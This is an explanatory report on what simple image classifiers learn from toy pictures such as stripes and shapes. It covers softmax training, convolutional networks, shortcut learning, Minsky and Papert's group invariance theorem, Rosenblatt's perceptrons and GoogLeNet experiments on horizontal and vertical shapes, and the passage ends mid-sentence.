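# What simple image classifiers learn: toy experiments with stripes, shapes and animals

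## How a toy experiment on a classifier works

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, chicken or dog. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers collect many pictures, label each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts the network until its answers agree with the labels, without writing a description of a cat into it. This works well, but it leaves the engineers unsure what the network has learned, because pictures of cats usually differ from pictures of dogs in more than the animal, such as in the background or lighting. To find out which differences a network relies on, researchers train small networks on very simple pictures, such as black and white stripes or single shapes, where they have chosen what distinguishes the categories.

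### From pixels to a label

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a grey image has one number for its brightness, so each 50-by-50 cat picture in Quanta Magazine's illustrated guide *How Can AI ID a Cat?* is a list of 2,500 numbers.

A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, works through a much smaller case: an image of four pixels and three categories, cat, chicken and dog. For each category the network holds four weights, one per pixel, and a constant. It multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds everything up:

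score for cat = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + x₄w₄ + b

Chicken and dog each have their own weights and constant. Suppose the scores for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score (2.72, 9.03, 1.35) and dividing each result by the total. That gives 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the network's answer is chicken.

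Training starts from random weights. For each labelled picture, the algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right label. A higher loss means a worse prediction. If the network gives chicken a probability of 0.69, cat 0.21 and dog 0.10, the loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. On the chicken picture, one step raises the chicken score and lowers the other two, cat about twice as much as dog because its probability was about twice as high. The algorithm repeats this over the whole collection many times. Larger networks have more layers between the pixels and the scores, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, but they train in the same way.

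Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of pictures on which the highest-scoring category matches the label. They can't train on accuracy directly, because a tiny change to a weight usually changes none of the answers, so accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The loss changes even when the answers don't. It keeps falling after every answer is right, because the network can scale up all its weights and assign higher probability to the right categories without changing any answers.

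### Fully connected and convolutional networks

In a fully connected network, every unit computes one weighted sum, with its own weight for every pixel. A layer of 1,000 units on a one-megapixel grey photograph therefore needs a billion weights, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*. Princeton University's lecture notes *Convolutional Nets* explain that such a network treats the image as one long vector and has to learn from scratch that nearby pixels are more related than distant ones. If someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, the network would learn exactly as well as before, though a person would see only noise. What the network learns about a shape in one corner is also stored in weights that don't apply to the opposite corner.

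A convolutional network (CNN) uses filters instead. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, which the network slides over the whole image, computing a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter. A 2-by-2 filter of ones gives a response of 4 where it lies exactly over a 2-by-2 patch of ones, and if the patch moves, the 4 moves by the same amount. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, a layer of 64 3-by-3 filters on a colour image has 1,792 weights and constants, whatever the image size. The drawback is that the value of a response doesn't show where in the image it arose, except near the borders, where shifting the input no longer simply shifts the output.

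A CNN must turn its feature maps into a single score per category. A fully connected layer could do this, but it would let the scores depend on position again. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions and passes on only that number. Pooling has no weights to train and, in the paper's words, "sums out the spatial information". The paper's main concern was accuracy on new pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, its network had an error rate of 10.41% with pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer instead. For toy experiments, the loss of position matters more. One of the textbook's exercises is to identify which of nine grid cells contains a digit. A network that averages over all positions cannot do this, at least on an idealised image whose edges wrap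 around, because all nine pictures give it the same averages.

### Why the training images cannot settle the rule

Go back to the four-pixel image, with two categories now. In every training picture of a cat the two upper pixels are white (x₁ = x₂ = 1), in every chicken they are black (x₁ = x₂ = 0), and the lower pixels are always black. Let the score be cat's lead over chicken, so that a positive score means cat. Here are three rules:

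- Rule A: 4x₁ − 2
- Rule B: 4x₂ − 2
- Rule C: 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2

Each rule gives +2 on every cat and −2 on every chicken, so each has perfect accuracy and the same loss on every picture, log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13. On a new picture with the upper left pixel white and the upper right pixel black, Rule A gives +2 (cat), Rule B gives −2 (chicken), and Rule C gives 0 (a tie). A million more training pictures like the original ones would not distinguish the rules, because the two pixels match in all of them.

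Gradient descent corrects each weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. The two upper pixels always have the same value, so their weights always get the same correction, and the gap between the weights is exactly the same at the end of training as at the start. If the weights start at small random values, the network therefore ends up with something close to rule C. Rule C fits the training pictures no better than A or B, so the even split comes from how gradient descent updates the weights.

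Larger networks can represent far more rules. Deep networks can typically fit every training example, even in collections of millions, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, so the error on the training images often can't distinguish between these rules.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines inductive biases as the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns for a given dataset. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term more broadly in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where it covers the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. The narrower sense suits toy experiments better, because the experimenter holds the pictures fixed and wants to know how the network affects what is learned from them.

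Some of these leanings have a known direction. Convolutions make location harder to use, the usual loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and gradient descent favours simple functions. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks always learn the easiest solution available. Taken alone, this is nearly circular, because the obvious way to find out which solution is easiest for a network is to see which one it learns. They accept that predicting the easiest solution would require disentangling all four components, and note that researchers can make strong claims about how training method and architecture interact only in simple cases. That seems to me the best argument for the toy experiments, since they are simple cases.

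### The procedure

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) has a typical modern set-up, with pictures of clothing pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The rest of this section uses it as an example to explain how an experiment works.

1. Choose the intended concept, the rule that the classifier is supposed to learn. Here it is the type of garment, out of ten.
2. Generate images in which every other property is under control. Each property either varies at random, regardless of the label, or follows the label to a known degree. Any property that helps to predict the label is a cue. The clothing images come in versions with three different planted cues: a coloured square in the upper left corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The cue agrees with the label in 50, 80 or 95 percent of images.
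3. Train the network on these images and labels.
4. Run the ordinary test, on new images from the same recipe.
5. Run shifted tests, on images that differ from the training images in one chosen respect. For the clothing set, the experimenter assigns the planted cue at random, so that it agrees with the label only one time in ten.
6. Infer the rule from the pattern of successes and failures.

Suppose, for example, that the square agrees with the label 95 percent of the time. A classifier that used only the square would score 95 percent on the ordinary test and 10 percent on the shifted one, while a classifier that used only the garment would score about the same on both. A result in between suggests that the classifier uses both.

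When the square matches the label on 95 percent of the training pictures, the other 5 percent distinguish the two rules. The network may still not learn the intended concept, because with enough weights it can follow the square on most pictures and memorise the exceptions. It would then classify about 95 percent of new pictures correctly if they were made the same way.

How the experimenter breaks the cue also matters. With two equally common categories, a network that follows a randomised cue gets 50 percent of the pictures right, the same as blind guessing. If the experimenter instead reverses the cue, so that it always points to the wrong label, the network gets 0 percent, while guessing still gets 50 percent. This is why pictures in which two cues point to different labels (conflict images) are useful.

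Testing a network on one kind of changed image is rarely enough. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared networks that did equally well on ordinary tests and found that they differed on harder ones. A network's result on one harder test often had little correlation with its result on another. So a network that handles a new background may still fail on a new colour, and a second network trained the same way may behave differently from the first. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, lists other checks from the same line of work: accuracy on separate subgroups, and paired inputs that differ in a single detail. Paired inputs are easy to make in a toy experiment, since the experimenter can redraw the same picture with a different square.

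Geirhos and colleagues say a good shifted test should differ clearly from the training images, have a well-defined right answer (which rules out white noise), and be difficult for most current models. The difficulty requirement makes sense for a public benchmark, but in a toy experiment a pass is as informative as a failure, provided the experimenter knows which rules the test would have caught. A pass eliminates those rules, but it never proves that the network has learned the intended concept, because any other rule that would also pass remains possible. This is one reason researchers also inspect the network's insides.

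### What control buys, and what it costs

An experimenter who draws the images knows which cues they put in, whereas nobody has a full list of the cues in a collection of photographs. Drawn images can still contain unexpected cues. In the star-and-moon images that Geirhos and colleagues made, the moons were smaller than the stars, so a classifier could have separated the two by counting white pixels.

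The drawback of toy images is that they look nothing like photographs. A planted square is crisp and always in the same corner, while a photograph holds many faint cues that overlap and partly agree. So the cue a classifier relies on in toy images is not very strong evidence of what it would rely on in photographs. Some researchers instead add artificial cues to real images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds either faint noise over the whole image or a small square, in a constant or random place, to real skin photographs and chest X-rays. The images are then realistic and the researchers know the added cue, but they don't know what other cues the hospital's equipment may have already left.

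### Shortcuts and overfitting

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to more challenging conditions. In a toy experiment, a shortcut passes the ordinary test and fails a shifted one. Overfitting is easier to catch, because an overfitted rule depends on peculiarities of the particular training images and so already fails on new images made with the same recipe.

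| Type of rule | Training images | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a solution (calls everything a coat) | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted (memorises each picture) | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut (goes by the coloured square) | passes | passes | fails |
| Intended concept (goes by the garment) | passes | passes | passes |

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) still uses this definition almost unchanged. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds the usual explanation, that classifiers often rely on patterns that are easier to learn than the task.

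Researchers also speak of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the involuntary body language of his trainer and other questioners. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the experimenter wanted the network to learn. Nothing in the training pictures marks the garment as the subject and the square as a distraction, so a network that classifies them by the square has solved the task it was trained on. The intended rule may also differ from the one a person would use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people.

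## Horizontal and vertical stripes, worked through by hand

Suppose we want a classifier to learn the direction in which stripes run. On a grid of 4 by 4 pixels, we can work out by hand what it learns instead. This example is a calculation made for this report, not a published experiment.

A white pixel has the value 1 and a black pixel the value 0. There are two training pictures. The horizontal one, H, has rows 1 and 3 white. The vertical one, V, has columns 1 and 3 white. The third grid shows H minus V, pixel by pixel.

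```
   H           V            H − V

1 1 1 1     1 0 1 0      0  +1   0  +1
0 0 0 0     1 0 1 0     −1   0  −1   0
1 1 1 1     1 0 1 0      0  +1   0  +1
0 0 0 0     1 0 1 0     −1   0  −1   0
```

### One picture of each kind

The pixel in row 1, column 2 is white in H and black in V. A classifier that answers "horizontal" whenever that pixel is white gets both pictures right without using the other fifteen pixels. Seven other single-pixel rules also work, because the two pictures differ in eight pixels.

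To see which rule training produces, we can use logistic regression. This is the cat, chicken and dog classifier cut down to two categories, so it needs only one score. A positive score means horizontal, and the probability of "horizontal" is 1/(1 + e^−score).

All weights start at zero, so both pictures score 0 and the probability is 0.5 for each. Gradient descent adds a multiple of H to the weights, because H should score higher, and subtracts a multiple of V, because V should score lower. With a step size of 1, the multiple is the size of the error, which is 0.5 for both pictures, so the weights become 0.5 × (H − V). The constant goes up by 0.5 for H and down by 0.5 for V, so it stays at zero. H now scores +2 and V scores −2. Both errors have shrunk to 0.12, so the next step adds 0.12 × (H − V) to the weights.

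The two errors stay equal at every later step, so the weights remain proportional to the third grid and training only changes their scale. When the scale reaches 1, H scores +4, because four of its eight white pixels lie on weights of +1 and the other four on weights of 0. V scores −4, because four of its white pixels lie on weights of −1 and the other four on weights of 0.

The classifier relies on eight pixels instead of one, which makes it sturdier against stray pixels. Changing a single pixel moves the score by at most 1, so it would take four changed pixels to bring H down to a tie, whereas the one-pixel rule fails as soon as its pixel changes. But the classifier is no closer to the concept. If the horizontal stripes move down one row, so that rows 2 and 4 are white (call this picture H′), each of those rows contributes −2 to the score. The total is −4, and the classifier labels the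 picture vertical. If the vertical stripes move one column to the right (V′, with columns 2 and 4 white), the score is +4 and the label is horizontal.

This happens because the score equals the number of white pixels a picture shares with H minus the number it shares with V. H′ shares none with H and four with V, so it is closer to the vertical training picture when resemblance is measured by overlap.

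The ordinary test would not reveal any of this, because it contains only H and V. The classifier gets 0 percent on a test with only the moved pictures and 50 percent, the same as guessing, on an equal mix of all four pictures.

### Both positions in the training set

The obvious repair is to train on all four pictures. For logistic regression this does not work, and the reason is an averaging argument.

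Each pixel is white in exactly one of H and H′, so the average of the two horizontal pictures is an even grey, with 0.5 in every pixel. The same holds for V and V′, so the two classes have the same average picture. With a linear score (a weighted sum plus a constant), the average score of two pictures is the score of their average picture. The two horizontal pictures therefore have the same average score as the two vertical ones, whatever the weights are. A rule that got all four right would need both horizontal scores above zero and both vertical scores below it, which would make the averages differ, so no linear rule can get all four right.

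A linear rule can classify three of the four pictures correctly. One such rule adds up the white pixels in rows 1 and 3, subtracts those in rows 2 and 4, and then subtracts 4. It gives H a score of +4, V and V′ a score of −4 each, and H′ a score of −12, so only H′ is misclassified. Logistic regression does not find this rule. When training starts from zero weights, the corrections from the four pictures cancel exactly, so the weights never move, and each picture keeps a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. No linear rule can reach a lower average loss here, because the loss is convex in the weights and any point where the corrections cancel is therefore a global minimum. The rule that gets three pictures right has a higher average loss, about 3.0, because it assigns H′ a very high probability of being vertical.

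The trouble can be located in two neighbouring pixels. Look only at columns 1 and 2 of the top row:

| Picture | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H | white | white |
| H′ | black | black |
| V | white | black |
| V′ | black | white |

A picture is vertical exactly when these two pixels differ. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Neither pixel alone predicts the label, because each is white in one horizontal and one vertical picture.

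This also suggests a rule that labels a picture "vertical" if the two corner pixels differ and "horizontal" if they match, which is correct for all four pictures. Logistic regression can't represent this rule, but a fully connected network with one extra layer can. One unit responds when the first pixel is brighter than the second, another responds when the second is brighter than the first, and the network outputs "vertical" if either responds. This network would classify every training picture correctly, in both phases, while ignoring fourteen of the sixteen pixels. If the vertical stripes were two pixels thick, with columns 1 and 2 white, the corner pixels would match and the network would wrongly output "horizontal".

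### The group invariance theorem

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, used averaging to prove that no linear rule can compute whether two pixels match. Such a rule would have weights α and β and a threshold θ such that αx₁ + βx₂ is above θ exactly when the pixels x₁ and x₂ are equal. Swapping the pixels does not change whether they match, so βx₁ + αx₂ would also be above θ in exactly those cases. Averaging the two inequalities gives another correct rule, in which both pixels have the weight (α + β)/2. The score of that rule depends only on how many pixels are white, and it would have to be above the threshold for no white pixels, below it for one and above it for two. This is impossible because a fixed weight multiplied by a count cannot fall and then rise as the count increases.

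Their group invariance theorem extends this to many pixels and to features more complicated than single pixels. Suppose a weighted sum of features answers a yes-or-no question correctly, and certain rearrangements of the pixels never change the right answer. Then there is also a correct weighted sum that gives equal weight to any two features that one of these rearrangements turns into each other. The rearrangements must form a finite group, so that doing one after another is again a permitted rearrangement and each can be undone. Rearranging a feature must also give one of the features in the sum. The proof works as it does for two pixels. The scores of all the rearranged versions of a picture fall on the same side of the threshold, and adding them up gives interchangeable features equal weight.

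A corollary covers the case where the features are single pixels and the rearrangements can move any pixel to any other pixel's position. All the weights can then be made equal, so the rule only counts white pixels and compares the count with a threshold. For the stripes, the rearrangements are the sixteen ways of shifting a picture by whole rows and columns, with whatever leaves at one edge coming back in at the opposite edge. If a linear rule got all four pictures right, a rule that only counted white pixels could too. But all four pictures have eight white pixels, so counting can't tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, and no linear rule can get all four right.

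The corollary still lets a linear rule succeed through a shortcut. If the horizontal pictures had three white rows out of four, in any position, they would each have twelve white pixels and the vertical ones eight, so a linear rule could separate the classes perfectly by brightness. The rule would work in every stripe phase but fail if the two classes were equally bright. The stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues had the same weakness because they differed in size.

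Minsky and Papert also define the order of a question as the smallest number k such that a weighted sum of features can answer it when each feature depends on at most k pixels. XOR has order 2, so features that depend on pairs of pixels are enough for it. They show that, in general, a rule whose answer doesn't change under the rearrangements can be written as a weighted sum of counts, where each count is the number of times one type of feature occurs in the picture. With edges that wrap around, the feature "a white pixel directly above another white pixel" occurs eight times in each vertical picture and never in a horizontal one, so this count alone is enough to tell the two kinds apart. A convolutional filter followed by pooling does the same kind of counting, of one small pattern over all positions.

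The theorem is exact only when moving a picture just rearranges its pixels. This is true of stripes that fill the grid but not of photographs, where moving the camera pushes part of the scene out of the frame. The theorem also concerns which rules exist, and training matters only if there is a solution to find.

### Rosenblatt's bars

Five years earlier, Rosenblatt (1962) had proved a closely related result in *Principles of Neurodynamics* and had run experiments on almost the same task. Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early kind of neural network that he meant as a model of the brain. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, describe a perceptron as making its decision by adding up evidence from many small tests.

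The proof concerns perceptrons in which every step is linear. Each pixel is white in some number of pictures from each class. If the ratio of those two numbers is the same for every pixel, no such perceptron can separate the classes. So a linear perceptron cannot tell apart two patterns that appear in every possible position. This is slightly stronger than Minsky and Papert's corollary, because these perceptrons have no constant threshold to compare a total with, so they cannot even separate a large pattern from a small one by counting white pixels.

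Rosenblatt therefore placed a layer of threshold units between the pixels and the answer. Each unit was connected to a few pixels chosen at random, and training changed only the weights from these units to the answer. The 40 pictures were 20 by 20 pixels, with edges that wrapped around. Each showed one bar, 4 pixels thick and 20 long, horizontal or vertical, in one of 20 positions. In the arrangement that worked best, three pixels excited each unit, one inhibited it, and the unit responded when its total input reached 2. Such a unit can favour one orientation by chance. If two of its exciting pixels lie in neighbouring rows but distant columns, some horizontal bars cover both and no vertical bar can.

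In one simulation, ten perceptrons all reached perfect performance within 300 training pictures when every mistake led to a correction in the right direction. When the corrections were in a random direction, only two of the ten reached it within 2,000. Neither result is much evidence about whether the perceptrons had learned the concept of a horizontal bar, because they were tested on the same bars they were trained on. Rosenblatt also worked out what would happen if the bars were labelled without regard to orientation, with even-numbered bars in one class and odd-numbered bars in the other. This task was harder because the two bars most similar to any given bar, each overlapping it by three quarters, always belonged to the opposite class. With suitable settings, a perceptron could still tend to get every bar right, so it could learn an arbitrary labelling as well as the distinction between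 horizontal and vertical.

According to Rosenblatt, a perceptron of this kind recognises a new pattern only when it overlaps enough with one it was trained on. If two kinds of pattern, equal in area and equally trained, appear in a part of the grid where neither appeared before, the pulls towards the two answers balance exactly, so the training doesn't help the perceptron tell them apart. The 4-by-4 classifier trained only on H and V did worse, because the moved stripes overlapped with the wrong training picture.

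### A convolutional solution

A convolutional network can do better, and for the stripes we can build one by hand. It counts the places where a pixel differs from the pixel directly below it. Each column of a 4-by-4 picture has three pairs of vertically adjacent pixels, so there are twelve pairs to check.

The network needs two filters, each two pixels tall and one pixel wide. The first subtracts the lower pixel from the upper one, so it gives +1 where white lies above black, −1 where black lies above white, and 0 where the two are equal. The second does the reverse. A rectifier after each filter replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then adds up the rectified outputs of both filters over all positions.

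For H the first filter gives +1 at eight places (between rows 1 and 2, and between rows 3 and 4) and the second at four (between rows 2 and 3), so the total is 12. For H′ the two filters swap roles and give four and eight, which is 12 again. For V and V′ no pixel differs from the one below it, so the total is 0. With a threshold of 6, halfway between, all four pictures get the right label. (A network that pads its pictures with a border of zeros would find extra differences at the edges.)

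The network would fail without the rectifier. The first filter's raw responses add up to 8 − 4 = +4 on H, 4 − 8 = −4 on H′, and 0 on both vertical pictures, so the horizontal pictures again have the same average score as the vertical ones. The averages must match because a filter followed by a sum is a linear rule, and the averaging argument covers every linear rule. The argument does not apply with the rectifier, because the score of an average picture is no longer the average of the scores. The even grey picture scores 0, but the two horizontal pictures that average to it score 12 each. For black and white pixels, the two rectified filters together compute XOR for each pair of vertical neighbours, so this network does what the corner rule did, twelve times across the whole picture.

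The hand-built network shows that a CNN can solve the task well, but a real network has to learn its filters from a random start, and training may not find a good solution.

### How the counting rule still misses the concept

The counting rule does not capture the concept "the stripes run horizontally", although it handles both stripe phases, uses the whole picture and has a sensible description. If the horizontal stripes are thicker, with rows 1 and 2 white and rows 3 and 4 black, the only differences are between rows 2 and 3. The total is then 4, which is below 6, so the rule classifies the picture as "vertical". A person would easily see that the stripes are horizontal.

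The mistake also depends on stripe phase, which the rule was supposed to handle. If the thick white stripe covers rows 2 and 3 instead, there are differences above and below it, the total is 8, and the answer is "horizontal". In the first picture, the stripe's upper edge falls outside the image, so there is no pair of pixels to compare there.

Fading the picture has a similar effect. If H is drawn with a dark grey of 0.4 in place of white, each difference shrinks to 0.4 and the total to 4.8, so the rule classifies it as vertical again. A checkerboard scores the full 12, the same as H, so the rule classifies it as horizontal even though it is no more horizontal than vertical.

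All of these errors come from using a fixed threshold for the amount of vertical change. The natural improvement is to also count horizontal differences (pixels that differ from their right-hand neighbour) and subtract them from the vertical count. The classifier then outputs "horizontal" if the result is positive and "vertical" if it is negative.

| Picture | Vertical differences | Horizontal differences | Threshold of 6 | Comparison |
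|---|---|---|---|---|
| H or H′ | 12 | 0 | horizontal | +12, horizontal |
| V or V′ | 0 | 12 | vertical | −12, vertical |
| Rows 1 and 2 white | 4 | 0 | vertical | +4, horizontal |
| H in dark grey (0.4) | 4.8 | 0 | vertical | +4.8, horizontal |
| Checkerboard | 12 | 12 | horizontal | 0, tie |

Both rules get all four training pictures right, so which one a classifier learns depends on its features. Logistic regression with both counts and weights starting at zero learns the comparison, because the corrections raise one weight exactly as much as they lower the other. With only the vertical count, it can only learn a threshold.

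The comparison can still fail if the experimenter had something else in mind. A solid white rectangle that fills rows 2 and 3 across the full width of the grid has 8 vertical and no horizontal differences, so both rules classify it as "horizontal". If the pixels in columns 2 and 4 of the rectangle are made black, it has vertical stripes, with 4 vertical and 6 horizontal differences. The comparison gives −2, the threshold rule gives 4, and both classify it as "vertical". That is correct if the experimenter wanted to teach "stripes running up and down", but wrong if they wanted to teach "a shape that is taller than it is wide", because the rectangle's outline has not changed. The original pictures left this open, since their stripes ran the full width or height of the image and the pattern always had the same direction as the shape. The same ambiguity matters for large networks such as GoogLeNet,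 which researchers have trained on horizontal and vertical shapes.

Adding more small filters does not always help. Minsky and Papert prove that a perceptron cannot decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, if each of its features depends only on a patch of limited diameter. The proof uses four long figures that are identical except at their two ends. The first figure is in pieces. Changing either end connects it, but changing both leaves it in pieces again. No feature covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. If each change alone raises the total above the threshold, both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly answers "connected". This is the XOR problem again, with the ends of a figure in place of two pixels. The same proof applies to a CNN that sums the responses of small filters and compares the total directly with a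 threshold. Deeper networks can avoid this limit because their later units take input from larger parts of the image.

The table lists the candidate rules with the number of pictures each gets right and a shifted test that would catch it.

| Rule | H and V | With H′ and V′ added | Shifted test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 is white → horizontal | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | Move the stripes by one pixel, or change only that pixel |
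| More overlap with H than with V → horizontal | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | Move the stripes by one pixel |
| More than 4 extra white pixels in odd rows than in even rows → horizontal | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | Move the horizontal stripes by one row |
| The two corner pixels match → horizontal | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Thicker vertical stripes (columns 1 and 2 white) |
| More than 6 vertical differences → horizontal | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Thicker horizontal stripes (rows 1 and 2 white), or fainter ones |
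| More vertical than horizontal differences → horizontal | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | A wide rectangle filled with vertical stripes, if the outline was the intended concept |

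## Trained networks on orientation and stripe frequency

The hand calculations ended with an ambiguous picture, a wide rectangle full of vertical stripes, so its outline is horizontal but its texture is vertical. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016) tried pictures of this kind on a real network in *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*. They trained it to tell horizontal shapes from vertical ones in one drawing style, then tested whether it could still do so in another.

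### GoogLeNet on horizontal and vertical shapes

They used GoogLeNet, a 27-layer CNN that had won several categories of a large image-recognition competition in 2014. The network started from random weights, with no pretraining on photographs, and trained for 1,000 steps. By then its loss was below 0.01, which corresponds to giving the right label a probability of about 99 percent. For each training set size, they repeated the training ten times with newly generated pictures and tested every network on 250 pictures per class.

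| Training pictures | Test pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filled rectangles | Filled ellipses | About 90% with 10 training pictures per class, nearly perfect with about 100 |
| Outlines of rectangles | Filled rectangles | Much worse, and the spread between runs did not shrink with more pictures |
| Outlines of rectangles and ellipses | Filled rectangles | Slightly better |
| Outlines of random shapes | New outlines of random shapes | Learned successfully |
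| Outlines of random shapes | Filled random shapes | Transferred |
| Outlines of random shapes | Filled rectangles | Better than after training on rectangle outlines |
| Outlines of random shapes | Random shapes with texture at right angles to the shape | Anything from perfect to guessing, with an extreme spread when there were more training pictures |

In the first result, the network seems to have learned the concept from very few pictures. The second result makes this less likely, because a person who can tell a wide outline from a tall one can still do so when the shape is coloured in. Stabinger and colleagues suspect that the network learned features specific to outlines, and they call this overfitting. In the terms used here, it is closer to a shortcut, at least for the random shapes, where the network also did well on new outlines and did much worse only when the drawing style changed.

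The last row matters most for anyone who trains such a network. All of the networks reached a tiny training loss, but some classified the textured shapes correctly and others did no better than chance. A lower training loss did not go with a better score on these shapes. Someone who trained a single network could have concluded either that such networks get the textured shapes right or that they don't, and could not have told from training which kind of network they had.

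### Which rules would fit these results

The difference counts from the stripe arithmetic may explain these results, but this is an interpretation, because Stabinger and colleagues measured accuracy and did not look at the filters. The example here is a shape 12 pixels long and 4 pixels thick, either lying down (wide) or standing up (tall), with outlines and stripes one pixel wide. The threshold rule and the comparison rule work as before, except that the threshold is now 28 vertical differences, halfway between the counts for the two outlines.

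| Picture | Vertical differences | Horizontal differences | Threshold of 28 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, outline | 44 | 12 | horizontal | horizontal |
| Tall, outline | 12 | 44 | vertical | vertical |
| Wide, filled | 24 | 8 | vertical (wrong) | horizontal |
| Tall, filled | 8 | 24 | vertical | vertical |
| Wide, vertical stripes | 12 | 48 | vertical (wrong) | vertical (wrong) |
| Tall, horizontal stripes | 48 | 12 | horizontal (wrong) | horizontal (wrong) |

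Ellipses are easy to classify under either rule. Every column of pixels that crosses a filled ellipse enters it once and leaves it once, as in a rectangle, so an ellipse 12 pixels wide and 4 high has the same edge counts as a rectangle of that size. A network trained on filled rectangles can therefore classify ellipses correctly by counting edges, without any other concept of "horizontal".

Outlines have inner and outer edges, and filling the shape removes the inner ones. The comparison rule still works on filled shapes, but the threshold rule labels them all vertical and scores 50 percent. Both rules are perfect on outlines, so training on more outlines can't favor one over the other. If some training runs end up near one rule and some near the other, the spread between runs will persist however many pictures there are, and the networks did show this persistent spread. Random shapes vary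 a lot in size and wiggliness, which makes a threshold on one count less reliable during training and may push the network towards the comparison rule. This would explain why random outlines prepared the network better for filled rectangles than rectangle outlines did.

The results for textured shapes fit this explanation less well. A network that counted fine edges by either rule would get all of them wrong, yet the bad runs did about as well as guessing. A network would score 50 percent if it gave every textured shape the same answer, or if outline and texture influenced its answers about equally. To get every textured shape right, a network needs a rule that ignores the texture, and blurring would provide one. If the network averages neighbouring pixels before it looks for edges, the fine stripes turn into an even grey, and the wide shape has 12 units of vertical difference against 4 of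 horizontal, which gives the right answer. GoogLeNet pools repeatedly, so it has both fine and coarse edges available, and training on outlines without texture doesn't favour either.

It is easy to see in a smaller network that training produces edge filters. Towards Data Science's *Decrypting Convolution Neural Network using simple images*, an informal walk-through, trains a small CNN on 50-by-50-pixel pictures of horizontal or vertical lines, about 600 per class. Its first layer has eight 7-by-7 filters, which start out random. After training, one filter responds to vertical lines and hardly at all to horizontal ones, and another does the reverse. The article compares them to the Prewitt operator, a classic edge detector that subtracts the pixels on one side of a point from those on the other, much as the two-pixel filters in the hand-built network did. The walk-through has no shifted test,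 so it doesn't show how the later layers combine the edges.

There is firmer evidence that networks classify shapes by pieces of edge. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, who trained several CNNs to tell squares from circles. The networks then classified squares as circles when their sides were made of short curved segments, and circles as squares when they were made of small corners.

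### Puzzles with an unplanned solution

An experimenter can also supply a shortcut by accident. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016), in *25 years of CNNs*, trained GoogLeNet and LeNet, a CNN from 1989, on visual puzzles. In each puzzle, two classes of pictures differ in an abstract property, such as whether two shapes are identical. Both networks had 20,000 training pictures per class. On the eight puzzles that depend on position, size or grouping, LeNet averaged 95 percent and GoogLeNet was almost perfect. On the puzzles that require comparing shapes, both mostly scored about 50 percent, but GoogLeNet reached 86, 91 and 95 percent on three of them.

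Stabinger and colleagues were suspicious of the exceptions, so they redrew the three puzzles with only identical shapes in every picture, which makes comparing shapes useless. GoogLeNet still scored 85, 90 and 93 percent, so it had not been comparing shapes. They concluded that it was using some pattern left behind by the program that drew the pictures. There may be a simpler explanation for one of the puzzles, where each picture contains two pairs of identical shapes and the classes differ in whether the distance between the shapes is the same in both pairs. Making all four shapes identical doesn't change the distances, so the positions alone could still reveal the class. LeNet also had an exception, scoring 98 percent on a puzzle about mirrored shapes drawn at 64 by 64 pixels. Its accuracy dropped to 50 percent at 128 by 128 pixels, which suggests that it had been using an artefact of drawing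 at a small size.

The later tests in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* are consistent with this. AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, started from weights trained to classify photographs and was 82.2 percent accurate at telling "same" from "different", but it was close to chance on new kinds of shapes.

### Networks trained on tilted photographs

Stabinger and colleagues point out that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to such tasks, along with whatever evolution built into the brain, while their GoogLeNet started untrained. They expected that training on the right pictures beforehand would be essential. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, show how training on photographs affects the way a network represents orientation, even when orientation is irrelevant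 to its task.

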